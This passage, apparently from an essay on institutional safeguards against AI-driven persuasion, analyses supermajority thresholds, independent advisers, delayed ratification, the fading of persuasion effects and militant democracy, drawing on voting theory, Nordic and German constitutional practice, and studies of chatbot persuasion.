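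Goodin and List compare a supermajority to the standard of proof in a criminal trial, where a jury should convict only if it is sure beyond reasonable doubt. Under Condorcet's conditions, and with even odds before the vote, the odds that the winning side is right are (p/(1 − p))ᵐ to 1, where p is each voter's chance of being right and m is the winning margin in votes. If p is 0.6, a lead of eight votes gives odds of about 26 to 1, or a probability of about 96 per cent.

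As long as the conditions hold, the strength of the evidence depends on the lead in votes, not the size of the electorate, so a vote of 504 to 496 is as good evidence as a vote of 8 to 0. In an electorate of 1,000, a two-thirds rule requires a lead of 334 votes, far more than is needed for near certainty. People who want such a rule for a large electorate must therefore have another reason, most likely that they doubt the conditions hold.

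Dietrich (2008), in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, argues that no single way of understanding the probabilities makes both competence and independence reasonable assumptions. For example, if many voters use the same persuasive adviser, each may be competent, but their votes are not independent, because the adviser can mislead many of them at once.

### One adviser for everyone

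Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's votes. It is 0 if they vote independently and 1 if they always vote alike. The average of n independent votes has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single vote, so the average becomes steadier as n grows. With correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The number of independent voters who would give an equally steady average, which statisticians call the effective number, is therefore

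n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 voters and a ρ of 0.05, the effective number of voters is 1,000/50.95, or about 20. Adding voters barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here. A million people with the same slight tendency to vote alike also count as about 20, so a referendum would be barely steadier than a vote of the council.

The effective number is only a rough guide because it measures how much the average varies, not how extreme the bad cases are. The bad cases matter most for choosing a threshold, so they need a separate example.

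Suppose every voter consults the same adviser, and it argues for an unsound change. There is a 20 per cent chance that it finds an argument that persuades 80 per cent of voters. Otherwise it persuades 30 per cent. Each voter then has a 40 per cent chance of being persuaded (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3), the same as each member of the council. Because the voters share an adviser, the chance that a majority of 1,000 voters supports the change is one in five, whereas it would be less than one in a billion if they decided independently.

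This is a simple case of Dietrich's problem. Averaged over all the arguments the adviser might find, each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, but the votes are not independent. Once the adviser has found its best argument, the votes are independent, but each voter is right only 20 per cent of the time. Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply in either case.

Raising the threshold helps these voters only if it goes above 80 per cent. The change gets either 30 or 80 per cent of the vote, so thresholds of one half, two-thirds and three-quarters each fail with probability 0.2.

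A sound change that convinces 70 per cent of people passes under a simple-majority or two-thirds rule, but a three-quarters rule blocks it. By the earlier rule for when binding is worthwhile, going from a simple majority to three-quarters is about as bad as a binding can be, because it stops none of the persuaded changes (bP = 0) and all of the learned changes like this one (bL = 1).

A supermajority threshold can work well in some cases. Suppose an adviser talked to a whole electorate and won over 48 per cent of a policy's opponents, as the AI did in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, while no supporters changed their minds. A policy that started with 30 per cent support would end up with about 64 per cent, so it would pass under a simple majority but fail under a two-thirds rule. If it started with 40 per cent, it would reach about 69 per cent and pass under both. Whoever sets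 the threshold would therefore have to know where opinion will start and how persuasive future advisers will be, but a constitution is meant to last longer than anyone can predict either.

### A second body with a different source

Suppose a second body must also approve the change by simple majority, and its members consult a different adviser. This adviser has the same 0.2 chance of finding a winning argument for the unsound change, independently of the first. Both bodies approve only if both advisers succeed, so the failure rate falls from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If both bodies use the same adviser, the failure rate stays at 0.2, regardless of how many members the second body has or how wisely they were chosen.

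Real advisers would probably fall between these cases. If r is the correlation between the two advisers' successes, the chance that both bodies approve is 0.04 + 0.16r. When r is 0.5, that chance is 0.12, which is still better than any threshold up to 80 per cent achieves on its own. Similar training could make r much higher.

A second body also makes learning a little harder. If each body independently misses one sound argument in ten, one body adopts nine sound changes in ten and two bodies adopt about eight. With the numbers from the earlier example (q = 0.7, L = 40, G = 10 and a burden of 1), the second body stops 80 per cent of the persuaded changes that get past the first and 10 per cent of the learned ones. It prevents an expected loss of 9.6 and causes an expected loss of 1.7, including the burden. If it shares the first body's adviser, it prevents no loss but still imposes the burden.

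A society could also have voters within a single body use different, independent advisers. The table gives the chance that the unsound change passes when each adviser serves an equal share of the voters. Each adviser has the same 0.2 chance of winning over 80 per cent of its users, and otherwise wins over 30 per cent.

| Independent advisers | More than half | Two-thirds | Three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
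| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 9.9% | 0.16% | 0.006% |

Under a simple majority, the voters are worse off with two advisers than with one, because the unsound change gets 55 per cent of the vote if either adviser finds its winning argument. A supermajority rule is useless without diverse advisers. With three advisers and a two-thirds rule, the unsound change passes less than 1 per cent of the time, and the sound change, which has 70 per cent support, still passes.

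A single body whose members use different advisers would be harder to maintain than two bodies with different advisers, even though the two arrangements look equally good. Members of one body talk to each other and may all drift to the most popular adviser, and it is hard to check which adviser influenced which voter. With separate bodies, the rule can at least specify which adviser each body may use, and a guardian can check that the contracts are with different companies.

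Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, notes that some constitutions require a qualified majority in one body to amend them, some require majorities in several, and some do both. Others accept a smaller majority in the legislature if a referendum backs the change. But these bodies differ mostly in how their members are chosen. The US Senate and House of Representatives, for example, have different terms and constituencies, but every member of both could consult the same chatbot.

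Choosing bodies by whom they represent can also give a group a veto over reforms that threaten its interests. In the 1840s John C. Calhoun, a senator from South Carolina and a defender of slavery, argued that the government should need the consent of each major interest to act. That would have given slave-owners a veto over abolition. The two bodies don't need to represent different interests to guard against persuasion. A society could draw both by lot from the same population and vary only where they get their arguments. One body might work with an adviser picked by the other side of the debate, or with no AI at all.

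### A persuader who knows the rule

The adviser in these examples succeeds or fails by luck. A persuader who knows the voting rule can choose whom to convince. In *Persuading Voters*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) study a politician who wants a group to approve a proposal. She designs an investigation, such as a pilot scheme, and everyone sees the result. She can't lie about the result, and the voters know how she designed the investigation and reason perfectly about it.

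In their first example, voters A, B and C decide by simple majority. If the proposal passes, exactly one of them will gain 1.1 and the other two will each lose 1. Each is equally likely to be the winner, so each expects to lose 0.3, and without more information all three would vote no. The politician designs an investigation that identifies one of the two losers and reveals nothing else. If it identifies C, A and B each have an even chance of being the winner. Both expect to gain 0.05, so they vote yes and outvote C. The same happens whichever loser it identifies, so the proposal always passes, and all three voters are worse off on average than if they had never heard the result.

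Everything the voters hear in this example is true, so an instruction to use only accurate arguments, like the one Costello and colleagues tested, would make no difference. A unanimity rule would change the outcome because the loser votes no. The politician couldn't get around the rule with a cleverer investigation, because each of the three voters would need to believe he was at least 48 per cent likely to be the winner. They can't all be right about that, since only one of them can win.

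Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule, the politician's influence never makes a majority of voters better off and often makes a majority worse off. Under unanimity, her influence never makes any voter worse off on average. If the voters would have rejected the proposal without her investigation, most of them do at least as well under unanimity as under simple majority.

A higher threshold can also make the politician reveal more. Suppose a proposal has a 30 per cent chance of being sound. All three voters want it only if it is sound, but they want to be 50, 60 and 75 per cent sure respectively before they approve. The politician designs a test that every sound proposal and some unsound ones pass. Under simple majority rule, she has to satisfy the voter who wants to be 60 per cent sure, so out of 100 such proposals she can let through 20 unsound ones alongside the 30 sound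 ones. Under unanimity, she has to satisfy the voter who wants to be 75 per cent sure, so she can let through only 10 unsound ones, and all the sound ones still pass.

This is an instance of a general result. If the voters rank the possible situations in the same order and would all agree on what to do if they knew the truth, each does at least as well under unanimity as under any lower threshold. If they share only the ranking, a majority of them still does at least as well under any supermajority rule as under simple majority rule, though some voters may find the highest thresholds too strict.

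The result is more favourable to supermajorities than the example of the shared adviser, where raising the threshold to three-quarters only did harm. The results differ because Alonso and Câmara's politician has to offer better evidence when the threshold rises, since her voters discount selected evidence exactly as much as they should. An adviser whose users can't do this may press harder instead. In the model, voters also have no information of their own, and the politician wants only to get her proposal approved. An adviser that wanted to keep things as they are would welcome a high threshold.

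Alonso and Câmara also explain why people might bind themselves with a vote threshold when a better rule is available in principle. Their voters would often do best to promise to reject any proposal unless the politician has revealed everything. But if she reveals a great deal and holds a little back, a majority will want to approve the proposal anyway, and will break the promise if nothing prevents it. The minority would find it hard to prove in court that the investigation was not informative enough. A vote threshold is easier to enforce because anyone can count votes. A society that resolved to ignore its AI advisers unless they had presented both sides fully would face the same difficulty in enforcing its promise.

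A persuader can sometimes also exploit the order of votes. One majority may prefer plan X to Y, another Y to Z, and a third Z to X, so whoever decides which pair is voted on last can decide which plan wins. Caplin and Nalebuff's *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988) shows that requiring 64 per cent to change the status quo prevents such cycles if people's attitudes are similar enough. Roughly, opinions must cluster around a single centre rather than split into camps. Coggins and Perali's *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* (1998) finds that the Venetian procedure for electing the doge, which dates from 1268, used a threshold that fits Caplin and Nalebuff's formula. Such a rule offers modest protection against a manipulative adviser. It doesn't ensure that the stable outcome is good, and its guarantee against cycles would no longer hold if an adviser divided people into hostile camps.

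### Who gains from a high threshold

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets a short list of democratic conditions, including treating all voters alike and both options alike. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* points out that an ordinary supermajority rule still treats all voters alike. It does not treat the options alike, because one of them wins by default. This defence of supermajority rules is correct but limited, because a rule that favours the default also favours the voters who prefer it.

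In *Constitutionalism under Complex Majoritarianism*, a chapter of her book on the history of supermajority rules, Schwartzberg (2014) accepts that high thresholds reduce instability. Her main complaint is that they can entrench bad norms, including injustices that date from a constitution's founding. She also argues that they give extra weight to a minority's judgement on arbitrary grounds. In an interview with CMC Forum, she said she was sure that supermajority rules had blocked some amendments she would have been sorry to see pass and others that would have done good, including the Equal Rights Amendment on sex discrimination.

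The minority that a supermajority rule favours does not have to be a vulnerable one. James Madison warned in 1788 that if ordinary decisions needed more than a majority, "the power would be transferred to the minority". In the twentieth century, American senators held up civil rights laws for Black citizens, themselves a minority, by using the rule that ending a debate required a supermajority. A higher threshold can even take influence away from small groups. Suppose an assembly has three parties with 38, 37 and 25 seats. Under simple majority rule, any two of them can pass a law, so the smallest is as useful a partner as the others. Under a two-thirds rule, a law needs the votes of both large parties, and they can pass it without the smallest.

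The minority's power raises a more specific problem with AI advisers, because an adviser can persuade a minority too. Suppose 70 per cent of voters have come to support legal protection for chickens, for good reasons, and a meat company runs an adviser. Under simple majority rule, the adviser must talk more than a quarter of the supporters out of their view. Under a two-thirds rule, it has to persuade only about one in twenty. The higher threshold therefore protects against persuasion in favour of a change but makes persuasion against it much more effective. It is a good safeguard only if persuasion will mostly come from those who want change, and in many moral disputes the richer side gains from the present arrangement.

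Defenders of supermajority rules can reply that some decisions should be biased toward one outcome. English juries may convict by ten votes to two but not by seven to five, and few people consider this unfair to the prosecution, since convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Goodin and List accept this for criminal trials and add that other supermajority rules need a similar justification. Irreversibility provides one for a vote on launching starships that cannot be recalled, but not obviously for a vote on whether to continue farming animals, because continuing also does irreversible harm.

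The default's effects may also change while its wording stays the same. A law that lets people keep whatever they find in space does little harm while nobody can get far from Earth. If amending it takes a two-thirds majority, it could one day determine who owns most of the galaxy, although the people who adopted it never considered that question.

Goodin and List propose a way to keep the high standard without the bias. Under their symmetrical rule, every option needs the same supermajority, including the one already in force. If none gets it, some other procedure decides. In their example, the state would license a mild drug as a medicine if it was 90 per cent certain that the drug worked, and ban it if it was equally certain that the drug did more harm than good. Otherwise, shops could sell it as a folk remedy without official approval.

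Supermajority rules leave more questions open. Goodin and List prove that no rule can treat both options alike, give minorities a veto and still produce a decision whenever one side has more votes. For some moral questions, it may be best to leave them open. If neither granting rights to animals nor refusing them wins two-thirds of the vote, regions could set their own policies, and people would learn something from the results. But this doesn't work for a choice that a whole species makes at once, because any outcome will amount to one option or the other.

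Schwartzberg's alternative, which she calls complex majoritarianism, is to amend constitutions by simple majority votes in the legislature at separate times, followed by ratification. *Melissa Schwartzberg's Counting the Many*, a review on the legal scholar Eric Posner's website, objects that this also favours the status quo, which was her complaint about supermajorities. It does, but a majority that holds firm eventually gets its way under her scheme, whereas a persuaded minority of 34 per cent can block a two-thirds vote indefinitely. Repeated majorities are also a better test than a single vote of whether an argument lasts, unless everybody is still listening to the same adviser.

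### Whether amendment rules make a difference

All of this assumes that a formal threshold affects how often people change their constitutions. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton tested that assumption in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014). They found that the amendment rule predicted constitutional change less well than "amendment culture", a country's shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, which they measured by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. Tsebelis reports that they studied 790 constitutions and that none of their measures of the formal rules had a statistically significant effect.

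If they are right, a society can't bind itself much by raising its voting threshold from half to two-thirds. Its habits would matter more, and an adviser that talks to people every day could change those habits.

Their measure of culture is open to doubt, however. Many countries keep the same amendment rule when they replace a constitution, so the old rate of amendment may partly reflect that rule, which Ginsburg and Melton wanted to separate from culture. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* notes, for example, that the United States scores as extremely resistant to amendment on their measure because nobody ever amended its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. But the Articles required every state to agree to any amendment. The obvious explanation is that this threshold was too high, which is evidence that formal rules matter.

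Tsebelis also objects that including the earlier amendment rate in the statistical model tends to hide the effects of other factors related to it. He built his own index of how hard constitutions are to amend and gave important amendments more weight than trivial ones. He also limited the analysis to 94 democracies, where governments are more likely to follow the written rules. With these changes, countries with stricter rules did make fewer significant amendments. The number varied widely among countries with lenient rules, because such rules allow amendments but don't cause them.

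His comparison seems the better guide to what a threshold would do, because a rule against persuasion is meant to stop large changes, and it hardly matters how many small corrections get through. But his index measures only how much change a rule prevents, not whether the blocked amendments were good or bad, which matters more to people who hope to learn from their advisers.

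## Delayed ratification

Delayed ratification adds a second vote after an interval. A vote threshold alone measures support on a single day, when an adviser's best argument may be freshest in everyone's mind.

Waiting can help in two ways. A view that an adviser has induced may fade before the second vote, and critics get time to check the adviser's facts and find what its argument left out. Unlike the first benefit, the second requires somebody to make counter-arguments and others to listen.

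### How three Nordic countries amend their constitutions

Sweden, Finland and Denmark each require two parliamentary votes on a constitutional amendment, with an election in between. The Swedish parliament's *Constitutional amendments pending decision* describes the interval as time to reflect and think through the consequences.

*The Instrument of Government* (2024), the central part of Sweden's constitution, requires a proposed amendment to reach the chamber at least nine months before the election, unless five-sixths of the constitutional committee agree to waive this minimum. If the Riksdag passes the proposal, it stays pending until after the election. A third of the members can force a referendum on election day. The referendum can block the amendment if most of those taking part vote against it and the votes against number more than half of the valid votes in the election. Otherwise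 the new Riksdag votes on exactly the same text.

Until now, ordinary majorities have been enough in both votes. Karpmyr (2026) reports in *Riksdagen ger grönt ljus till flera grundlagsändringar* that the Riksdag gave final approval to a stricter rule on 4 November 2026. According to the Riksdag's *Enhanced protection of democracy and the independence of the courts*, at least half of all members will have to support an amendment in the first vote and two-thirds in the second. The rule applies from April 2027 and moves Sweden away from the repeated simple majorities that Schwartzberg recommends.

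Amending Finland's constitution requires a simple majority in one parliament and then, after an election, two-thirds of the votes cast in the next. But if five-sixths of those voting declare a proposal urgent, the sitting parliament can adopt it by two-thirds without waiting for an election. Denmark has no such shortcut. After the parliaments before and after an election have passed the same bill, voters decide in a referendum within six months, and the amendment needs the support of a majority of those voting and at least 40 per cent of the whole electorate.

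Holding an election before ratification changes who decides as well as when. An adviser that has persuaded one set of members must also persuade their successors. This offers little protection if the voters and both sets of members all consult the same adviser.

Tying the wait to elections also makes its length depend on the calendar. On 4 November the Riksdag confirmed its new amendment rule, 13 months after first approving it. On the same day, Karpmyr reports, it confirmed a ban on Holocaust denial after two and a half years, and a rule protecting the parliamentary ombudsmen from dismissal after almost three and a half. A week later it confirmed a package that lets the state take Swedish citizenship from some dual nationals. Legit.ng's *Sweden Approves New Citizenship Rules Affecting People With Dual Nationality* (2026) dates the first vote to 20 May, less than six months earlier. Losing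 citizenship is a graver matter than the procedure for dismissing an ombudsman, but the citizenship package had the shortest wait because it was proposed late in the parliamentary term.

The same package made abortion a constitutional right. Albeu's *Sweden enshrines the right to abortion in its constitution* reports that 292 members voted for the package and 51 against. The Left Party and the Greens supported the abortion right but voted against the package because they objected to other parts and could not vote on each part separately. Requiring identical wording prevents anyone from adding something new to the text after the election, but it also prevents members from using what they learned during the interval to improve it.

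### How fast persuasion fades

The best measurements of how long AI persuasion lasts concern political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect on British participants' opinions remained a month after they had talked to GPT-4o.

An American experiment published in *Nature* found something similar. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that more than 2,300 people talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in the 2024 presidential election. Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points out of 100 towards him, and Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved about 2.3 points towards her. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiment, says that roughly a third of the effect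 remained a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues waited much longer, surveying 2,782 of their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on these people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remainder that could be due to chance.

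These results suggest that the effect more than halves in the first month and then takes about six months to halve again. They don't fit a constant rate of fading, which would leave practically nothing after ten months, or a drop to 40 per cent with no further fading. This is only a rough fit, because the studies used different AI models and participants, and the ten-month figure is imprecise. Moral views may also behave differently, as the ratings in Teng and colleagues' small study showed no sign of fading after two weeks.

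Fading does not prove that an argument was bad. The human persuaders presumably made some sound arguments, yet their effects faded at least as much as the AI's. A delay separates learning from persuasion only if learned views last longer, and there is some evidence that they can. In an experiment that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024, an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the full reduction remained two months later. But most of those theories were false, and it isn't clear that the effect of a sound moral argument would last as well.

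### How long to wait

Suppose an adviser raises support for an unsound amendment by 12 percentage points. The table shows how much of the shift remains if it halves every month, if it levels off at half its initial size, and if it follows the rough fit to the experiments.

| Months after the persuasion | Halves every month | Levels off at half | Rough fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 4.7 |
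| 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 6 | 1.7 |

If a 12-point shift in opinion halves every month, it will be at 6 points after one month and 1.5 after three. If it instead falls to 6 points in the first month and then levels off, it will still be at 6 after three. Researchers who stopped measuring after one month could not tell the two patterns apart, and nobody can choose a sensible fixed delay without knowing which one the shift follows.

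The right delay also depends on how close the vote is. If the amendment had 46 per cent support before the adviser's campaign, it will fail the second vote once the shift has shrunk below 4 points. That takes about seven weeks if the shift halves monthly and about two and a half months on the rough fit. If the shift levels off at 6 points, no delay is long enough. With 48 per cent initial support, the shift has to shrink below 2 points, which takes about eleven weeks if it halves monthly but eight and a half months on the rough fit.

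A society could measure support during the interval and vote again only once support is stable, rather than fixing the date in advance. But support may stabilize around a view produced by persuasion. Opponents who expect to lose could also delay the vote by keeping opinion unsettled.

### Forgetting where an argument came from

Sometimes an argument becomes more persuasive with time, which psychologists call the sleeper effect. *Opinion Dynamics Model with Bounded Confidence and the Sleeper Effect* traces this finding to the psychologist Carl Hovland's research on *The Battle of Britain*, a wartime film.

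*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings about fake news, explains the usual mechanism. Someone hears a persuasive message, then discounts it after learning a reason to doubt it, for example that its source is unreliable. Over time, they still remember the message but stop associating it with the reason for doubt, so they find it convincing again.

Kumkale and Albarracín's 2004 meta-analysis of such experiments found that people became more persuaded over time when both the arguments and the reason for doubt had made a strong first impression. The increase was larger when people were able and motivated to think about the message, and when they learned the reason for doubt only after hearing the message. A person who reflects carefully with a skilled AI adviser, and then reads that the company behind it has slanted its answers, meets all these conditions.

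The doubt can fade quickly. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, a laboratory study of how people respond to corrections, the researchers thought 45 minutes would be enough for the immediate effect of a source's credibility to disappear. Doubts about an adviser someone uses every day may well last longer, but a delay of several months gives them plenty of time to fade.

This is also a reason not to apply the figures for fading to everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI, so participants had no warning about the source that they could later forget. An adviser's influence may fade less in people who distrusted the adviser at first.

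Whoever organises the second vote can take a simple precaution against the sleeper effect by reminding people where the main arguments came from and what critics found wrong with them. Anna could do the same by writing down, on the day she decides to give away her house, which adviser suggested it and what doubts she has.

### What happens during the wait

In most of these experiments, people had only one or two conversations about an issue, whereas a real adviser would remain available throughout the delay. Suppose the 12-point shift halves every month, but the adviser produces the same shift again after one month and after two. At three months, the remaining effects are 1.5, 3 and 6 points, for a total of 10.5, so the delay has achieved almost nothing. This assumes that the effects add up, which nobody has yet tested.

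*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* covers experiments on messages that prepare people to resist misleading claims. One experiment tested whether repeating such a message after about ten days would reduce how much its effect had faded by day 30, and the paper concludes overall that boosters aimed at memory make the protection last longer. An adviser that repeats a moral argument every week could similarly prolong a person's agreement with it, even without intending to manipulate them.

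People may also build their lives around the new view while they wait. Suppose Anna has to wait a year before giving away her house. In that time she might take a job with an animal charity, make most of her friends there and stop seeing relatives who disagree with her. When the year ends, dropping her new view would mean losing her friends and perhaps her job, so her continued belief is weaker evidence that the view is right. Similarly, companies may invest in the expectation that a country will pass an amendment, then lobby for its confirmation.

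Small actions may not have this effect. About four and a half months after their donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the participants another £1, and those the AI had persuaded no longer donated detectably more than the others. A job and a circle of friends are much bigger commitments than a gift of a few pence.

An adviser can also argue that there is no time to wait. Sweden and Finland both allow some shortening of their procedures if five-sixths of the relevant body agree. This threshold is high but reachable. The 292 votes for the Swedish package were just over five-sixths of the Riksdag's 349 members. The claim of urgency may be true, since animals die while people debate whether to farm them. A temporary measure that lapses unless the second vote confirms it is a safer response than shortening the procedure. This could work for reversible steps, such as a one-year halt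 on licensing new farms, but not for irreversible ones, such as launching a starship.

### Waiting without the adviser

A person can stop an adviser from renewing its influence by waiting without consulting it on the question. Anna could tell the adviser not to discuss animals or her house for three months, while she goes on reading and talking to other people. In the example, 1.5 points of the shift would remain at the end instead of 10.5. This restricts what she hears, like the wax in the *Odyssey*, but only from one source and for a limited time.

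The drawback is that she loses the adviser's help when she most needs to test the argument. The adviser might have given her the best objections to its own case, and it could have told her that a study she relies on has since failed to replicate. The limits of the question are also hard to enforce. An adviser could avoid mentioning chickens but still discuss compassion or people who regretted their caution, and her friends may repeat what their own advisers have told them.

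Keeping a whole country free from persuasion during the delay is much harder, especially since the Nordic interval includes an election campaign. A smaller body, such as a panel drawn by lot, could go without an adviser for a few months.

Dividing the interval into two parts would make sense. In the first, critics and rival advisers would have full access to the people deciding and would publish their objections. In the second, nobody would consult an adviser on the question, and the vote would come at the end. People would hear the case against the change while they could still ask about it, and their view would have some time to fade if only constant repetition was sustaining it. Researchers could test how much the second part adds by having an AI persuade a group of volunteers, letting a random half keep discussing the issue with it, and comparing the two halves three months later.

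### What waiting costs

Delaying a sound change usually loses much less of its benefit than blocking it permanently. If the change would do good at a steady rate for 40 years, waiting one year loses 2.5 per cent of that good. With the numbers from the earlier decision rule (q = 0.7, L = 40, G = 10 and a burden of 1), the delay causes an expected loss of about 1.2, so it is worthwhile if it stops about a tenth of persuaded changes.

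That is too favourable, because some sound changes will fail the second vote. Their supporters may lose interest, or an unrelated issue may decide an election. If one sound change in ten fails for such reasons, the delay has to stop about 15 per cent of persuaded changes to be worthwhile. That is still less than the 26 per cent required of the binding in the original example.

The average does not show who is harmed by a delay. In 1860 almost four million people were enslaved in the United States. If Americans had been ready to vote for abolition then, waiting a year would have meant almost four million more person-years of slavery, all endured by people other than those who had chosen to wait. Lengthening the delay from two and a half months to eight and a half, as the closer vote in the earlier example would require, would have added about two million person-years.

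## Eternity clauses and militant democracy

A large and patient enough majority can overcome any supermajority requirement or delay. Some constitutions therefore forbid certain changes altogether, or allow the state to ban parties that work towards them. A democracy that protects itself by restricting its opponents' political rights is called a militant democracy.

The German jurist Karl Loewenstein, who emigrated to the United States after the Nazis took power, gave militant democracy its name. In *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I*, Loewenstein (1937) described fascism as a worldwide movement that already controlled more territory and people than constitutional governments did. He saw it more as a technique for winning power than as a set of ideas. It worked on people's emotions, while the democratic rights to speak and organise protected it. He thought constitutional government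 could appeal only to reason, so it would lose unless it restricted its enemies' methods, for instance by outlawing party militias.

His contrast between emotion and reason would be little help against an AI adviser that persuades with factual claims, because such persuasion looks much like the reasoned discussion he wanted to protect. The systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments persuaded people this way.

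### The lesson of Weimar

Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 had no eternity clause, so parliament could change any part of it by a two-thirds vote. On 23 March 1933, parliament passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. The act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. After the war, many Germans concluded that a democracy needs limits that even a very large majority can't remove.

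But Weimar is a poor example of a persuaded majority. The Nazis' best result in a free national election was 37 per cent, in July 1932. When parliament voted on the Enabling Act, the Communist members were in prison or in hiding, and stormtroopers stood inside the building. The republic also had legal defences. The authorities had banned the Nazi Party after its failed coup in 1923, then let it re-form in 1925. An eternity clause would have needed officials willing to enforce it in 1933, and few were. Weimar is a good reason to guard against people who combine legal methods with force, but it is weaker evidence about what to do when most citizens have sincerely changed their minds.

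### Germany's two bindings

The political theorist Schupmann identifies three linked features of militant democracy: unamendable rules, restrictions on political rights, and a constitutional court with the final say. The *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), the country's current constitution, has all three.

Most amendments to Germany's Basic Law need a two-thirds majority in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the country's division into states or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Like the Corwin Amendment, it does not explicitly protect itself, so in theory parliament could repeal it first and then change what it had protected. Most German constitutional lawyers think it is implicitly protected too.

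Article 21 allows the Federal Constitutional Court to ban a party that seeks to undermine or abolish the "free democratic basic order". Only the Bundestag, the Bundesrat or the federal government can apply for a ban, and six of the eight judges hearing the case must agree to it.

Article 79(3) works like Ulysses' ropes, since Germans may argue for any constitutional change but there are some that parliament can't enact. Article 21 is closer to the wax in his crew's ears, because voters no longer hear a banned party's views from an organised party that can stand for election, though people may still hold and express those views.

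### A party too weak to ban

The Court has banned two parties, the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. In 2003 it abandoned a case against the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) because the state had paid informants among the party's leaders. Four of the seven judges wanted to continue, but the case needed more votes to proceed.

The Bundesrat tried again in 2013, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017) explains why this attempt failed too. The basic order covers only what a free constitutional state can't do without: human dignity, equal participation by all citizens, and public authority that obeys the law and answers to independent courts. To be banned, a party must oppose at least one of these through its aims or its supporters' behaviour. It must also work towards its aims actively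 and systematically, because Article 21 does not prohibit opinions. Finally, there must be specific and weighty signs that the party could succeed, a condition the Court calls potentiality.

The NPD met every condition except the last. It wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined people, with few rights for anyone else. But it had fewer than 6,000 members, and in more than fifty years it had never permanently kept seats in a state parliament. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) records that it won 1.3 per cent of the vote in the 2013 federal election. Other parties would not work with it. The judges treated the NPD's dominance of one tiny village, Jamel, as a special case and unanimously refused the ban.

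The potentiality condition reversed the Court's 1956 position that a party could be banned even if it had no prospect of success in the foreseeable future. The Communists won only 2.2 per cent of the vote in 1953, so they might well have escaped a ban under the newer test.

The condition fits the earlier rule for when a binding is worthwhile, because banning a party with no chance of succeeding prevents no loss but still takes a choice away from its voters. However, it makes the state wait until the party could succeed, and by then a ban affects far more voters and is harder to enforce. Parliament responded in 2017 by amending Article 21 so that the Court could cut off a hostile party's public funding without proof of potentiality. In January 2024 the Court cut off funding for the NPD, by then called Die Heimat, for six years.

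### The dispute over the AfD

Potentiality would probably not be an obstacle in a case against Alternative for Germany (AfD), a much larger far-right party. In June 2026, Știrile ProTV's *Instanța din Bavaria a decis că AfD poate fi supravegheată* put the party at about 29 per cent in national polls, ahead of Chancellor Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats (CDU) at 20. The argument is mainly about the aims of the party as a whole.

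On 2 May 2025 the domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, announced that it had reclassified the AfD from a suspected to a confirmed right-wing extremist organisation. The new classification was not a ban, but it would have allowed closer surveillance, according to Anews' *German court blocks intelligence agency from labeling AfD as extremist* (2026). The AfD sued three days later. According to a press release by the Cologne administrative court (Verwaltungsgericht Köln), *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (2026), the BfV argued that an ethnic idea of the German people prevails in the party and is the basis for constant agitation against migrants and Muslims.

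On 26 February 2026 the court ordered the BfV not to use the new classification until it decides the full case. The court was sufficiently certain that some people in the AfD were working against the basic order, but it did not find that they set the character of the whole party. Dagens' *Court finds evidence insufficient for nationwide extremist label*, drawing on *Der Spiegel*, reports that the judges thought some demands, such as a ban on minarets, conflicted with human dignity. They were not convinced that the party's term "remigration" meant mass deportations including German citizens.

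Lawyers remain divided over whether to seek a ban on the AfD. A report commissioned by the Society for Civil Rights concluded in June 2026 that an application for a ban would probably succeed. Henrich's *Warum so viele Juristen ein AfD-Verbotsverfahren fordern* says that the report's researchers evaluated more than three million records and references, and that over 1,000 jurists later signed an open letter calling for proceedings. Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, advised against proceedings because he thinks the legal conditions are currently hard to prove. A May 2026 poll shown in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* found 47 per cent of respondents against a ban and 38 per cent for one.

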